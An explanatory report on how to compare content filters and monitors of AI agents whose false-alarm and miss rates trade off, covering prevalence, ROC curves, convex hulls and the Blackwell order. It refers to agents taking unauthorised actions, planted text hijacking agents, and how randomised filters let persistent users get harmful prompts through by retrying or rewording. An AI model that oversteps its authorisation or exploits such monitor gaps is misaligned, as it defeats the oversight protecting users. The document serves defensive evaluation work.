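# Comparing content filters and misbehaviour detectors when their error rates trade off

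## How a detector makes two kinds of error

Companies that offer large AI models run automated classifiers alongside them. Some are content filters, which check user messages and model answers for harmful material, such as help with building a weapon. Others monitor AI agents, programs in which a model runs commands, edits files or sends messages on a user's behalf, for actions the user never authorised. This report calls both kinds *detectors*. A detector can make two kinds of error. It can flag something harmless (a false alarm) or let something harmful pass (a miss). Developers often have to choose between a detector that raises more false alarms and one that misses more real cases. The choice depends on factors outside the detector, such as how common real harm is in the traffic and how much harm each kind of error does.

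### From a request to a flag

OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers who use the company's content filter, gives "how to shoplift" as an example of "illicit" content. When a user types this phrase, a filter first has to turn it into a number, its *score*. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a benchmark of content moderators, does this by asking a language model to choose between (A) flag and (B) do not flag, then reading the probability the model gives each option. If the model gives 0.42 to (A) and 0.18 to (B), with the rest spread over other words, the score is (A)'s share of the two options' total, 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70.

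The *threshold* is the score above which the detector flags an item. With the same text and model, the detector flags the shoplifting request at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8. Some ways of computing a score need less compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the protected model's internal activations and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1.

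OpenAI's filter returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm. In the guide's sample output, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which is flagged, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which is not. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, and warns that these policies may need adjusting when it upgrades the underlying model.

Developers decide separately what happens after a flag. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, blocks attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning. It sends a dual-use virology request made to Claude Opus 5.5 to Opus 5, a less capable model, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes similar rerouting to the older GPT-5.2 and acknowledges that it can affect legitimate security work. An OpenAI help page says some GPT-5.6 requests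 go through a slower second automated check, after which the answer either continues or stays hidden. Developers can also queue flagged items for human review.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks the riskier actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a flag blocks the action and the agent looks for another route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

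### Counting the errors

Suppose 1,000,000 requests reach a filter and 1,000 of them are harmful. The share of harmful items, here 0.1%, is the *prevalence*. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that a detector flags, and each such flag is a *false alarm*. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful items that it does not flag. The *catch rate*, which most papers call recall, is the share of harmful items that it does flag, or one minus the miss rate. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are harmful.

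Now let two detectors, A and B, read the same million requests.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 1% |
| Miss rate | 30% | 5% |
| False alarms (of 999,000 harmless) | 999 | 9,990 |
| Catches (of 1,000 harmful) | 700 | 950 |
| Misses | 300 | 50 |
| All flags | 1,699 | 10,940 |
| Precision | 41% | 8.7% |

Detector B catches 250 more harmful requests than detector A but raises 8,991 more false alarms, about 36 for each extra catch. These counts alone don't determine which detector is better, because that also depends on how bad a missed harmful request is compared with a false alarm.

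Real detectors can differ widely in which kind of error they make. Hu ran several small open-weight language models as moderators on the same items, half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% of the harmless items but missed 54% of the harmful ones. Their accuracies, 54% and 68%, don't show that Llama's errors were mostly false alarms and OLMo's were mostly misses.

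Error rates also depend on what counts as one item. Anthropic counts single actions, and reports that auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. *DreamGuard* (2026), which presents a detector for agents, counts whole trajectories, meaning everything an agent does on one task, and treats a trajectory as flagged if the detector flags any step in it. If a detector has a false positive rate of 0.4% per action, and its errors are independent, then a harmless trajectory of 100 checked actions has a 0.996<sup>100</sup>, or about 67%, chance of raising no false alarm. The same detector's false positive rate per trajectory is therefore about 33%. Its miss rate will usually look better when counted by trajectory, though, because a flag on any step of a harmful trajectory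 counts as a catch, even if that step was harmless.

### Precision when harm is rare

Detector B makes the right call on 99% of harmless requests and 95% of harmful ones, and still more than nine in ten of its flags are wrong. The reason is that there are 999 harmless requests for every harmful one, so a small share of the harmless pile outnumbers nearly all of the harmful pile. With π for the prevalence,

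$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{catch rate}}{\pi \times \text{catch rate} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false positive rate}}$$

Holding the error rates of A and B fixed and changing only π gives the following.

| Prevalence | Precision of A | Precision of B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| 7.18% | 98% | 88% |
| 0.23% | 62% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 41% | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 6.5% | 0.9% |

The top row shows a balanced benchmark such as Hu's, where both detectors look nearly flawless. The next two rows come from one dataset. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a filter for Taiwanese users, built from a pool in which 7.18% of prompts are unsafe. The paper calls this share natural for conversations between people and AI systems. But a language model generated about half of the unsafe prompts in the pool, and most of the others come from a discussion board. In the actual chat logs,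 an automatic screen picked 930 of 21,012 distinct prompts for human labelling, and the annotators judged 48 of those unsafe. That is 0.23% of the logs, or somewhat more if the screen missed any.

Some kinds of content are rarer still. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It also cautions that the estimates are sensitive to small differences in measurement.

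A precision figure means little without the prevalence at which it was measured. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for spotting misbehaving agents, reports a language-model judge that catches 95.4% of rogue runs with a false positive rate of 5.6%. At the test set's prevalence of 8.1%, its precision is about 60%. If one run in a thousand were rogue, the same error rates would give a precision of 1.7%. The benchmark's pattern-matching detector, StaticGuard, has a precision of 8.9%, almost the same as B's in the running example, but this is a coincidence. StaticGuard flags 78% of harmless runs, so its flag raises the chance of harm only from 8.1% to 8.9%, while a flag from B raises it from 0.1% to 8.7%, about 87 times.

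### Moving the threshold

Twenty invented items can show how a detector trades one kind of error for the other. Ten harmless items score 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.22, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.75. Ten harmful ones score 0.30, 0.52, 0.55, 0.68, 0.70, 0.82, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98. The harmful items mostly score higher, but the two groups overlap.

| Threshold | False alarms (of 10 harmless) | Misses (of 10 harmful) |
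|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 5 |

Raising the threshold can only remove items from the flagged set. Each harmless item removed means one fewer false alarm, and each harmful item removed means one more miss. One error rate can therefore fall while the other stays the same, as when only harmless items score between the old and new thresholds, but no single change to the threshold can lower both.

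Sameni (2026), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, puts this in general form. Write F<sub>n</sub>(τ) for the share of harmless items that score below a threshold τ, and F<sub>p</sub>(τ) for the same share among harmful items. Then

$$\text{false positive rate} = 1 - F_n(\tau), \qquad \text{miss rate} = F_p(\tau)$$

As the threshold τ rises, the shares of harmless and harmful items scoring below it grow or stay the same, so the false positive rate can't rise and the miss rate can't fall.

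A detector's *operating point* is its pair of error rates at one threshold. The operating points at all thresholds form the *ROC curve* ("receiver operating characteristic"), which by custom shows the catch rate against the false positive rate. The detector flags nothing at one end of the curve and everything at the other. Prevalence is not in the formula for either rate, so if harmful requests become rarer but do not change in kind, the ROC curve stays the same while precision drops.

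Some detectors don't let the user trade one kind of error for the other. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a paper on the limits of runtime checks for agents, tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's open content filter, using only its verdict of safe or unsafe, which gives a single operating point. On a curated set of violations, the filter missed 15% and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless items. On AgentDojo, a test suite in which planted text tries to hijack an agent, it missed 46% and wrongly blocked 10%. A detector's operating point therefore depends on the kind of harm, and a filter trained on harmful content may do much worse on harmful actions.

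### A moved threshold and a better detector

A developer can reduce false alarms by raising the detector's threshold or by building a detector that better separates harmful from harmless items. Raising the threshold moves the operating point along the same curve of false alarms against missed items, so the detector usually misses more harmful items, whereas a better detector has a new curve. Either change could explain a reported fall in false alarms.

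*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a paper on formal guarantees for guard classifiers, shows the effect of changing only the threshold by using two thresholds for each classifier. One maximises the catch rate minus the false positive rate. The other equals the lowest score of any known harmful item, so the classifier misses none of them. In the invented example, these thresholds are about 0.5 and 0.3, and moving from the higher to the lower removes the one remaining miss but adds two false alarms. Suppose instead that retraining lowers the scores of the two highest-scoring harmless items from 0.60 and 0.75 to 0.40 and 0.48, and changes no other scores. At a threshold of 0.5, the retrained detector has one miss and no false alarms, whereas the old detector avoided false alarms only with a threshold high enough to miss five harmful items.

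Holding one error rate fixed and comparing the other is the clearest way to tell the two changes apart. Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, did roughly this with two systems for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The older system checked prompts and answers separately, while the newer one read each answer together with its prompt. They set the thresholds so that each system refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, then had people try to get past them. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older system and 2 in 226,000 on the newer, a bit less than half the rate. This suggests that the newer detector is better, though two weaknesses are too few to give a precise rate, and weaknesses per attempt are only a proxy for a miss rate.

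Their final production system is a stronger case. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic, where its predecessor had refused 0.38%, and it also held up better against attack than any other system they tested. No shift along a single curve improves both sides at once. (A flag rate is not quite a false positive rate, since it includes the correct flags: detector A flags 0.17% of all traffic with a false positive rate of 0.1%.)

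Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer cases in which a biology request to Fable 5 was redirected to a weaker model. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules to allow more benign requests and retrained it on new data, so the boundary moved and the detector probably improved as well. According to the announcement, the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content, but no miss rate is given from before or after the change. Without those rates, outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from moving the boundary and how much from a better detector.

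Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has the opposite gap. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked the auto mode classifier and Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but no false positive rate accompanies those figures. Lowering the threshold for flagging could have produced the same drop. However, on a fresh set of attacks, the new version missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. A lower threshold only adds flags, so it cannot cause new misses. The scoring itself must have changed, unless the classifier gives slightly different answers from run to run. Anthropic says that it mainly gave the classifier more context about the environment it protects. This changed the detector itself, but without the false positive rate, readers cannot tell whether it improved the trade-off between misses and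 false positives.

The same check applies to A and B, which could be two unrelated products or one classifier run at two thresholds. B has more false alarms and fewer misses than A, which is also what lowering A's threshold would produce, so their error rates cannot show which is the case. Comparing their decisions on individual requests might help. If A flags even one request that B lets pass, and both always give the same text the same score, then B is not A with a lower threshold.

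## When one detector beats another at fixed thresholds

Detector A has a false positive rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 30%, detector B has 1% and 5%, and detector C has 0.5% and 4%. C raises half as many false alarms as B and misses fewer harmful requests, so a developer can prefer C to B without knowing how common harmful requests are or how serious a miss is. One detector *dominates* another when it is at least as good on both error rates and better on at least one of them.

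Dominance gives only a partial ranking. Neither A nor C dominates the other, because C raises five times as many false alarms and A misses far more. Most developers would probably choose C, but that choice depends on how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss, which they can't work out from the error rates alone. A large advantage on one error rate doesn't establish dominance if the other rate is even slightly worse. For example, a detector that never flags anything has a false positive rate of zero, so a detector that raises even one false alarm in a million doesn't dominate it, however few cases it misses.

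Often, neither of two detectors dominates the other. In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett reviewed two studies that compared the whole ROC curves of several classifiers on a total of sixteen datasets. Only one dataset had a classifier that dominated all the others.

### Four guards on the same items

To compare operating points fairly, both detectors must be tested on the same items, because a detector tested on easier items would look better on both error rates. Hu's Safety-Flag benchmark meets this condition, with 198 to 200 items from each of seven existing datasets.

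The datasets differ in what they count as harmful:

- BeaverTails pairs prompts with answers and sorts them into 14 categories of harm.
- XSTest sets harmless prompts that sound dangerous beside prompts that really are unsafe.
- Ethics describes moral and immoral actions.
- WildGuard collects harmful and harmless prompts, including some written to trick a model.
- Aegis applies a fine-grained list of safety violations to prompts and exchanges.
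- ToxiChat covers offensive dialogue.
- ToxiGen covers statements about social groups.

Hu keeps each dataset's own labels and maps them to "flag" or "do not flag". As a check, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabelled 150 items without seeing the existing labels. Both agreed closely with those labels (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.89 and 0.87), but less closely on the Aegis items (0.68 and 0.61).

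Hu ran four open "guards", models trained specifically to moderate content, on six of the datasets. The comparison leaves out Ethics because these guards aren't meant to catch immoral actions. The rates below are averages over the six datasets, which together contain about 600 harmless and 600 harmful items.

| Guard | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
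| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |

WildGuard dominates Aegis, with a lower false positive rate and a lower miss rate, but none of the other five pairs has a dominant detector. From ShieldGemma to Llama Guard 3 to WildGuard, the false positive rate rises and the miss rate falls, so none of these three dominates another. Aegis misses fewer harmful items than ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 but has a higher false positive rate than either, so it neither dominates them nor is dominated by them.

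WildGuard's lead over Aegis amounts to about 34 fewer false alarms and 35 fewer misses. Each guard was trained on data that overlaps the dataset of the same name, which may make both guards' error rates look lower than they should. Even if WildGuard had made no errors on its own dataset, its average error rates over the other five would be 15.7% and 13.1%, still below Aegis's averages over all six. This supports WildGuard's lead but doesn't prove it, because Aegis's averages might also fall without WildGuard's dataset.

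The ranking also holds only at the thresholds tested. Hu used each guard's own verdict, which fixes one operating point per guard, but a developer could have chosen another. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose a threshold for each of their probes, which detect requests for help with cyberattacks, by minimising a weighted mix of the two error rates on validation data. They put the most weight on false alarms from ordinary, harmless prompts, and other weights could have given the same probes different operating points. Likewise, Aegis at a higher threshold might reach a false positive rate below 13.1%, where WildGuard's tested point would no longer dominate it. Ruling that out would require comparing whole ROC curves.

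### Choosing between detectors at random

A developer who has two detectors can also reach points between them. For each item, the system flips a weighted coin, uses the second detector with probability q, and otherwise uses the first. If the detectors have false positive rates f<sub>1</sub> and f<sub>2</sub> and miss rates m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub>, the mix has

$$f = (1-q)f_1 + q f_2, \qquad m = (1-q)m_1 + q m_2$$

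On a graph of miss rate against false positive rate, these points form the straight line between the two detectors. Suppose a developer can accept a false positive rate of at most 10%. WildGuard exceeds this limit, and Llama Guard 3 meets it but has a miss rate of 34.5%. Using WildGuard on a random 62% of items and Llama Guard 3 on the rest gives a false positive rate of 9.9% and a miss rate of 19.9%.

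Two trivial detectors are always available. One never flags anything, so it has a false positive rate of 0% and a miss rate of 100%, and the other flags everything, so its rates are reversed. A detector that picks randomly between these two for each item flags items without reading them, and its false positive and miss rates always add up to 100%.

The best points that a developer can reach by mixing detectors, including the trivial ones, form the *convex hull*. Provost and Fawcett proposed this "ROC convex hull" for comparing classifiers when prevalence and the relative harm of each kind of error are uncertain. They plot the catch rate rather than the miss rate, so better detectors lie to the "northwest" in their graphs.

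We can find the hull by starting from the detector that never flags and switching to the detector that removes the most misses for each false positive it adds. The table shows how many percentage points the miss rate falls for each percentage point added to the false positive rate.

| Move to | From never flagging | From Llama Guard 3 | From WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 13.1 | – | – |
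| Llama Guard 3 | **13.6** | – | – |
| WildGuard | 6.8 | **2.8** | – |
| Aegis | 4.5 | 1.3 | – |
| Always flagging | 1.0 | 0.4 | **0.1** |

The first move is to Llama Guard 3, the second to WildGuard and the last to flagging everything, and these are the corners of the hull. Aegis is not on the hull because another detector dominates it. ShieldGemma is not on it either, even though no single detector dominates it.

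To see why, suppose the system runs Llama Guard 3 on a random 79% of items (more precisely, 0.038/0.048) and lets the rest through unchecked. The false positive rate is then 0.79 × 4.8%, or 3.8%, the same as ShieldGemma's, but the miss rate is 48.1%, against ShieldGemma's 50.2%. If the system checks 78% of items instead, both rates are slightly lower than ShieldGemma's.

This result matters even to a developer who would never flip a coin. Suppose each false alarm has one fixed cost and each miss another. The cost of the mix is then a weighted average of the cost of running Llama Guard 3 and the cost of running no filter. At least one of those options therefore costs no more than the mix, which costs less than ShieldGemma. If false alarms are so costly that ShieldGemma would cost less than Llama Guard 3, running no filter would cost even less. Provost and Fawcett give the general rule that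 a classifier has the lowest expected cost under some combination of costs and prevalence if and only if it lies on the hull.

With one or two fewer false alarms among the roughly 600 harmless items, though, ShieldGemma would have been on the hull. Its policy also covers only four types of harm, and Hu reports that ShieldGemma misses most of the harmful items in BeaverTails. A developer who cares only about those four types might measure a much lower miss rate.

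A mix can also combine two thresholds of one detector. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) gives the example of using a threshold of 0.2 with probability 0.3 and a threshold of 0.4 otherwise. On some performance measures, randomising can beat any fixed rule when many items share the same score, because a single threshold has to flag all of those items or none.

### Models that err in opposite directions

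Hu's main finding about the general-purpose language models in Safety-Flag concerns *error direction*, the false positive rate minus the miss rate. Llama-3.1-8B has a false positive rate of 85% and scores +0.77, while OLMo-2-7B has a miss rate of 54% and scores −0.44. In two ToxiGen examples, Llama flags a person's account of coming out to their parents, and OLMo passes a slur-free statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools. The directions barely change when Hu reruns the models with different random seeds.

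In the benchmark's figures, several models are worse than another model on both false alarms and misses. Hu's conclusion that models with lower false alarm rates miss more therefore holds for many pairs, but not all. The table below averages Hu's results for each dataset over the same six datasets used to test the guards, so that all ten detectors are compared on the same items.

| Model | False positive rate | Miss rate | Dominated by |
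|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 11.0% | 50.0% | Llama Guard 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7% | 22.7% | WildGuard |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20.2% | 8.7% | none |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.5% | 7.7% | none |
| Mistral-7B | 39.8% | 10.8% | Qwen2.5-32B, Gemma-2-9B |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.3% | 9.0% | Qwen2.5-32B, Gemma-2-9B |

Llama raises many false alarms for almost no benefit. Gemma-2-9B misses slightly fewer harmful items with a third of the false alarms. Even a crude system that flags a random 17% of items and uses WildGuard for the rest would match Llama's miss rate of 9.0% with a lower false positive rate, about 28%. An error direction score can't show that Llama is worse, because it records only which kind of error is more frequent.

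Four of the ten detectors are on the hull: Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-2-9B. Gemma's place there depends on about one harmful item in 600. Hu treats the Qwen2.5-32B results as only indicative, because the model ran once and its numerical precision differed between datasets.

Sameni warns that a classifier that strictly dominates another may still do worse on some subgroups. For example, Gemma has a lower average than Llama on both error rates across all seven datasets, but Llama misses fewer harmful items on Ethics, Aegis and ToxiGen, so neither model dominates on those three. On Ethics, Llama does this by flagging every item, as the trivial detector would.

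A prompted model's operating point also depends on details of the prompt. Hu took four of the models and three of the datasets and swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". Llama's false positive rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%. On Ethics, OLMo's false positive rate rose from 3% to 73%, while the share of harmful items it missed fell from 80% to 2%. The swap reversed the error direction in four of the twelve model-dataset pairs, while rewording the instructions reversed it in only one. A label like "over-flagger" therefore describes a model together with its prompt. The guards ran through their own interfaces, so this test does not show whether they have the same weakness.

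### When people can try again

The error rates of a random mix apply when the system judges each item only once. Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta give the example of a spam filter in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*. If the filter randomly rejects a message 99% of the time, a spammer can send hundreds of copies and expect some to arrive. With 300 copies, the chance that at least one gets through is 95%.

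Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) state in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that a classifier which gets an item right with probability p on each independent try gets it right N times in a row with probability p<sup>N</sup>. Repetition doesn't lower this probability if the classifier always gives the same answer to the same item.

One retry reverses the comparison between ShieldGemma and the mix that beat it. The mix leaves 21% of items unchecked, so a harmful request that Llama Guard 3 would flag has a 21% chance of passing on each try. If every user with a harmful request can send it twice, the mix's miss rate rises from 48% to 59%, and with ten tries it rises to about 94%. ShieldGemma's miss rate stays at 50%, provided it always gives the same text the same verdict.

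A mix of two real guards holds up better, because a request that both would flag never gets through. But a request that either guard would miss will eventually get through if someone keeps retrying it. For Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, the eventual miss rate is between 34.5% and 45.4%, depending on how far their misses overlap. This is no better than Llama Guard 3 alone and far worse than WildGuard alone.

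Lucas and colleagues tested how repeated attempts affect image classifiers. They compared two versions of a defence that adds noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote. One version draws new random noise every time, and the other reuses the same noise. As the number of attempts grew, the random version became less accurate than the fixed one at every number of copies they tested.

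Randomness can help against other kinds of attacker. The same paper cites evidence that it hinders attackers who use a model's answers to refine an input step by step. In one of the paper's own experiments, which used an attack that optimises the image, a defence that cleans images with a generative model kept 88% accuracy with fresh noise and 67% with fixed noise. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives cases in which a random rule beats every fixed one because people change their features to suit the rule. Fewer people will find a change worthwhile if it takes money or effort and acceptance is uncertain, but this doesn't deter a user who can resend a prompt for free.

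One remedy is to pick the detector using a number computed from the text with a hash function, which gives the same output for the same input but looks random across inputs. Resending the same text then gains nothing. Cotter and colleagues prove that overall error rates stay close to those of the random mix, as long as no single input makes up much of the traffic. *ADS-C* (2026), which proposes a defence against copying a model through its answers, similarly makes one random draw per input from a fixed seed. The paper acknowledges that the same inputs then get a wrong answer every time.

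Hashing doesn't stop someone from getting a new draw by changing the text slightly. Cotter and colleagues note that a spammer could do this by varying only the spaces in a message. They propose grouping similar inputs and giving each group one draw, but somebody has to define "similar", and having fewer groups weakens the guarantee on the error rates. For a filter that faces people who reword their prompts, the corners of the hull are therefore safer than the mixes between them. This means ShieldGemma could be useful to a developer who can accept a false positive rate of at most 4%, has to leave the thresholds alone and rules out mixing, because it would be the only one of the four guards that qualified.

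## When one detector is better at every threshold

WildGuard dominated Aegis at the thresholds Hu tested, but a different threshold for Aegis could have changed that. A developer who can move thresholds, or whose customers will each set their own, needs to compare whole ROC curves. One ROC curve *dominates* another if its catch rate is at least as high at every false positive rate and higher at some. If one detector's curve dominates the other's, the developer can prefer that detector without knowing where anyone will set the threshold.

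### Two curves that cross

Suppose two detectors both give harmless items scores that follow N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Harmful items follow N(2,1) on the first detector and N(2.5,2) on the second, so the second scores them higher on average but spreads them twice as widely. Write Φ(x) for the share of N(0,1) that lies below x. At a threshold t, both detectors have a false positive rate of 1 − Φ(t), and their catch rates are

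$$\text{first: } \Phi(2-t), \qquad \text{second: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{2.5-t}{2}\right)$$

These are equal when 2 − t = (2.5 − t)/2, which gives t = 1.5 and a false positive rate of 6.7%.

| False positive rate | Threshold | First catches | Second catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 14% | 38% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 37% | 53% |
| 6.7% | 1.50 | 69% | 69% |
| 20% | 0.84 | 88% | 80% |

A filter that refuses requests may have to keep its false positive rate near 0.1%, where the second detector catches almost three times as much as the first. For a screen that only picks items for a closer look, a false positive rate of 20% might be acceptable, and there the first detector misses 12% and the second 20%. Neither detector is better for both uses, even though the first has the larger area under its curve (0.92 against 0.87).

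### Scores as evidence

A fair comparison makes the best use of each detector's scores. A detector that gives harmful items low scores has a poor ROC curve, but anyone who knows this can flag the low scores instead. The *likelihood ratio* of a score is how many times more likely that score is for a harmful item than for a harmless one. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Optimal Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves* (Hajek and Kang, 2022) explains that flagging the items with the highest likelihood ratios, and breaking ties at random where necessary, gives the highest catch rate for a given false positive rate. The resulting curve is concave, so choosing at random between two of its points gains nothing.

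For the first detector, the likelihood ratio of a score s is e<sup>2s−2</sup>. It rises with the score, so a plain threshold is already the best rule. For the second, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\exp\!\left(\frac{3s^2+5s-6.25}{8}\right)$$

which is lowest at s ≈ −0.83 and rises again below that. A score of −4 is very rare, but it is 7.6 times likelier for a harmful item than for a harmless one, because the harmful scores spread so widely. The best rule therefore flags a few extremely low scores as well as the high ones. This moves the crossing only from 6.7% to about 6.8%, so a plain threshold loses little here.

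Likelihood ratios also explain why the curves cross. A score of 4 has a likelihood ratio of about 1,100 on the second detector and 400 on the first, so it is stronger evidence of harm on the second. But the first detector is better at establishing that an item is harmless, because a score of −1 on it has a ratio of 0.02, while the second detector's ratio never falls below 0.18.

### The Blackwell order

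An ROC curve describes only decisions to flag or not to flag. Developers often have more options, such as sending an item to a human reviewer or to a weaker model. The *Blackwell order* ranks one detector above another if users can do at least as well with the first, whatever their options and payoffs.

Statisticians define this order for "experiments", meaning any source of observations whose probabilities depend on an unknown state, which here is whether the item is harmful. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) gave a method for comparing two experiments. Other researchers then proved that this method agreed with an earlier one when the number of possible outcomes is finite, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) removed that restriction.

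The order has an equivalent definition that doesn't use payoffs. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2020) describes it as "garbling", where one experiment ranks above another if adding noise to its outcomes can reproduce the other's. Adding noise to the outputs of detector C, which has a false positive rate of 0.5% and a miss rate of 4%, can reproduce detector B's error rates. Keeping a random 98.9% of C's flags and flagging a random 0.51% of the items it passes gives B's rates of 1% and 5%. This method can't turn A into B, because it would require keeping about 135% of A's flags. It can't turn B into A either, because keeping enough of B's flags to catch 70% of harmful items also keeps too many false alarms.

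The Blackwell order can rank detectors that simple dominance at fixed thresholds leaves unranked, such as Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Dropping a random 24% of Llama Guard 3's flags and flagging a random 0.16% of what it passes gives ShieldGemma's measured error rates, so Llama Guard 3 ranks above ShieldGemma on those figures. This ranking assumes that users can add noise or care only about average payoffs.

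### Why the two rankings agree

Blackwell's 1953 paper states that when there are only two possible states, all the methods of comparison it considers are equivalent and reduce to comparing the two kinds of error. For detectors, this means the Blackwell order is the same as dominance between ROC curves, provided users base their decisions on likelihood ratios. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* illustrates the reason by comparing the sets of "risk vectors", or expected losses, that a user can achieve with each experiment. If every error has a loss of one, the risk vector is the operating point, and the edge of the set is the ROC curve.

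One half of the proof assumes that adding noise to the first detector's scores reproduces the second's. Any decision rule then has the same error rates on the noisy scores as on the second detector's scores, so the first detector's best curve lies on or above every point of the second's.

The other half has to get from flag-or-not decisions to decisions of every kind. Take a developer who can allow an item, send it to a reviewer or block it. In invented units, allowing an item costs 100 if it is harmful, a review always costs 5, and blocking costs 20 if the item is harmless. When the probability of harm is p, the expected costs are 100p, 5 and 20(1 − p). The cheapest choice is to allow up to p = 5%, review from there to 75%, and block above that. Compared with allowing everything, the saving is

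$$100\max(p-0.05,\,0) + 20\max(p-0.75,\,0)$$

Each term is the saving from a single yes-or-no decision, the first about acting when p is above 5% and the second about acting when p is above 75%. For a break-even probability t and prevalence π, the average of max(p − t, 0) over all items is the largest value of

$$\pi(1-t)\times\text{catch rate} \;-\; (1-\pi)\,t\times\text{false positive rate}$$

that any flagging rule can reach. A higher catch rate raises this value and a higher false positive rate lowers it, so a detector with a dominating curve does at least as well at every t. Both terms of the saving are then at least as large, and so is their sum.

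The same argument works for any set of options. Each option's expected payoff is a straight line in p, so the best available payoff is a convex function of p. Any such function can be built from a straight line and positive multiples of max(p − t, 0) for different values of t. The straight line doesn't affect the comparison, because correct probabilities average to the prevalence whichever detector produces them.

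This argument depends on there being only two states. If a policy distinguishes harmless, dual-use and harmful requests, the user's uncertainty involves two separate probabilities. Convex functions then no longer break down into such a simple family, and a detector that is better for every yes-or-no decision may not be better for more complicated ones.

### How large the advantage can be

The Blackwell order does not rank A and B, and when it does rank two detectors, it doesn't measure how much better one is. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, measure this with the *informativeness gap* of one predictor over another, which is the largest advantage in average payoff that the first has in any decision. To keep payoffs on a common scale, they consider only decisions in which each action's payoff differs by at most 1 between the two states.

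The gap has a separate value in each direction. If both predictors are calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they state match how often harm occurs, the gap of the first over the second is zero exactly when the second is at least as good in every decision. If both gaps are positive, the Blackwell order can't rank the pair, and each gap is the most that a user could lose by picking the wrong predictor. For calibrated predictors,

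$$\text{gap of 1 over 2} = 2\max_t\,\big[S_1(t)-S_2(t)\big]$$

where S(t) is the average of max(t − p, 0). The largest advantage always occurs in a decision with one break-even probability t, for the same reason that such decisions were enough in the proof. A yes-or-no test of the Blackwell order uses the same function. As QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* describes, it checks whether one set of probabilities is a more spread-out version of the other with the same mean.

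Applying the formula to A and B requires replacing each verdict with the true probability of harm given that verdict. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the probability of harm is 41% after a flag from A and 0.03% after a pass from A. For B, it is 8.7% after a flag and 0.005% after a pass.

| Prevalence | Gap of A over B | Gap of B over A |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0063 | 0.190 |
| 0.1% | 0.0011 | 0.0005 |

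At the lower prevalence, A's advantage is largest for a user who should act when the probability of harm exceeds 8.7%, because such a user gains nothing from B's flags. B's advantage is largest for a user who should act when that probability exceeds 0.03%. On a balanced test set, though, B's largest advantage is 30 times A's. Prevalence changes the size of the gap between two detectors but not their Blackwell order, so a developer can't assume that a gap measured on a balanced benchmark will be the same on real traffic.

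Estimating the gap directly from traffic also takes a lot of data. Feng and colleagues prove that the number of labelled predictions needed to keep the error within ε grows as 1/ε². For an error of 0.0005, about half of A's advantage at 0.1% prevalence, 1/ε² is 4 million. Measuring the error rates on separate harmful and harmless samples, then combining them with the prevalence, would need far fewer labels.

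### When the stated probabilities are wrong

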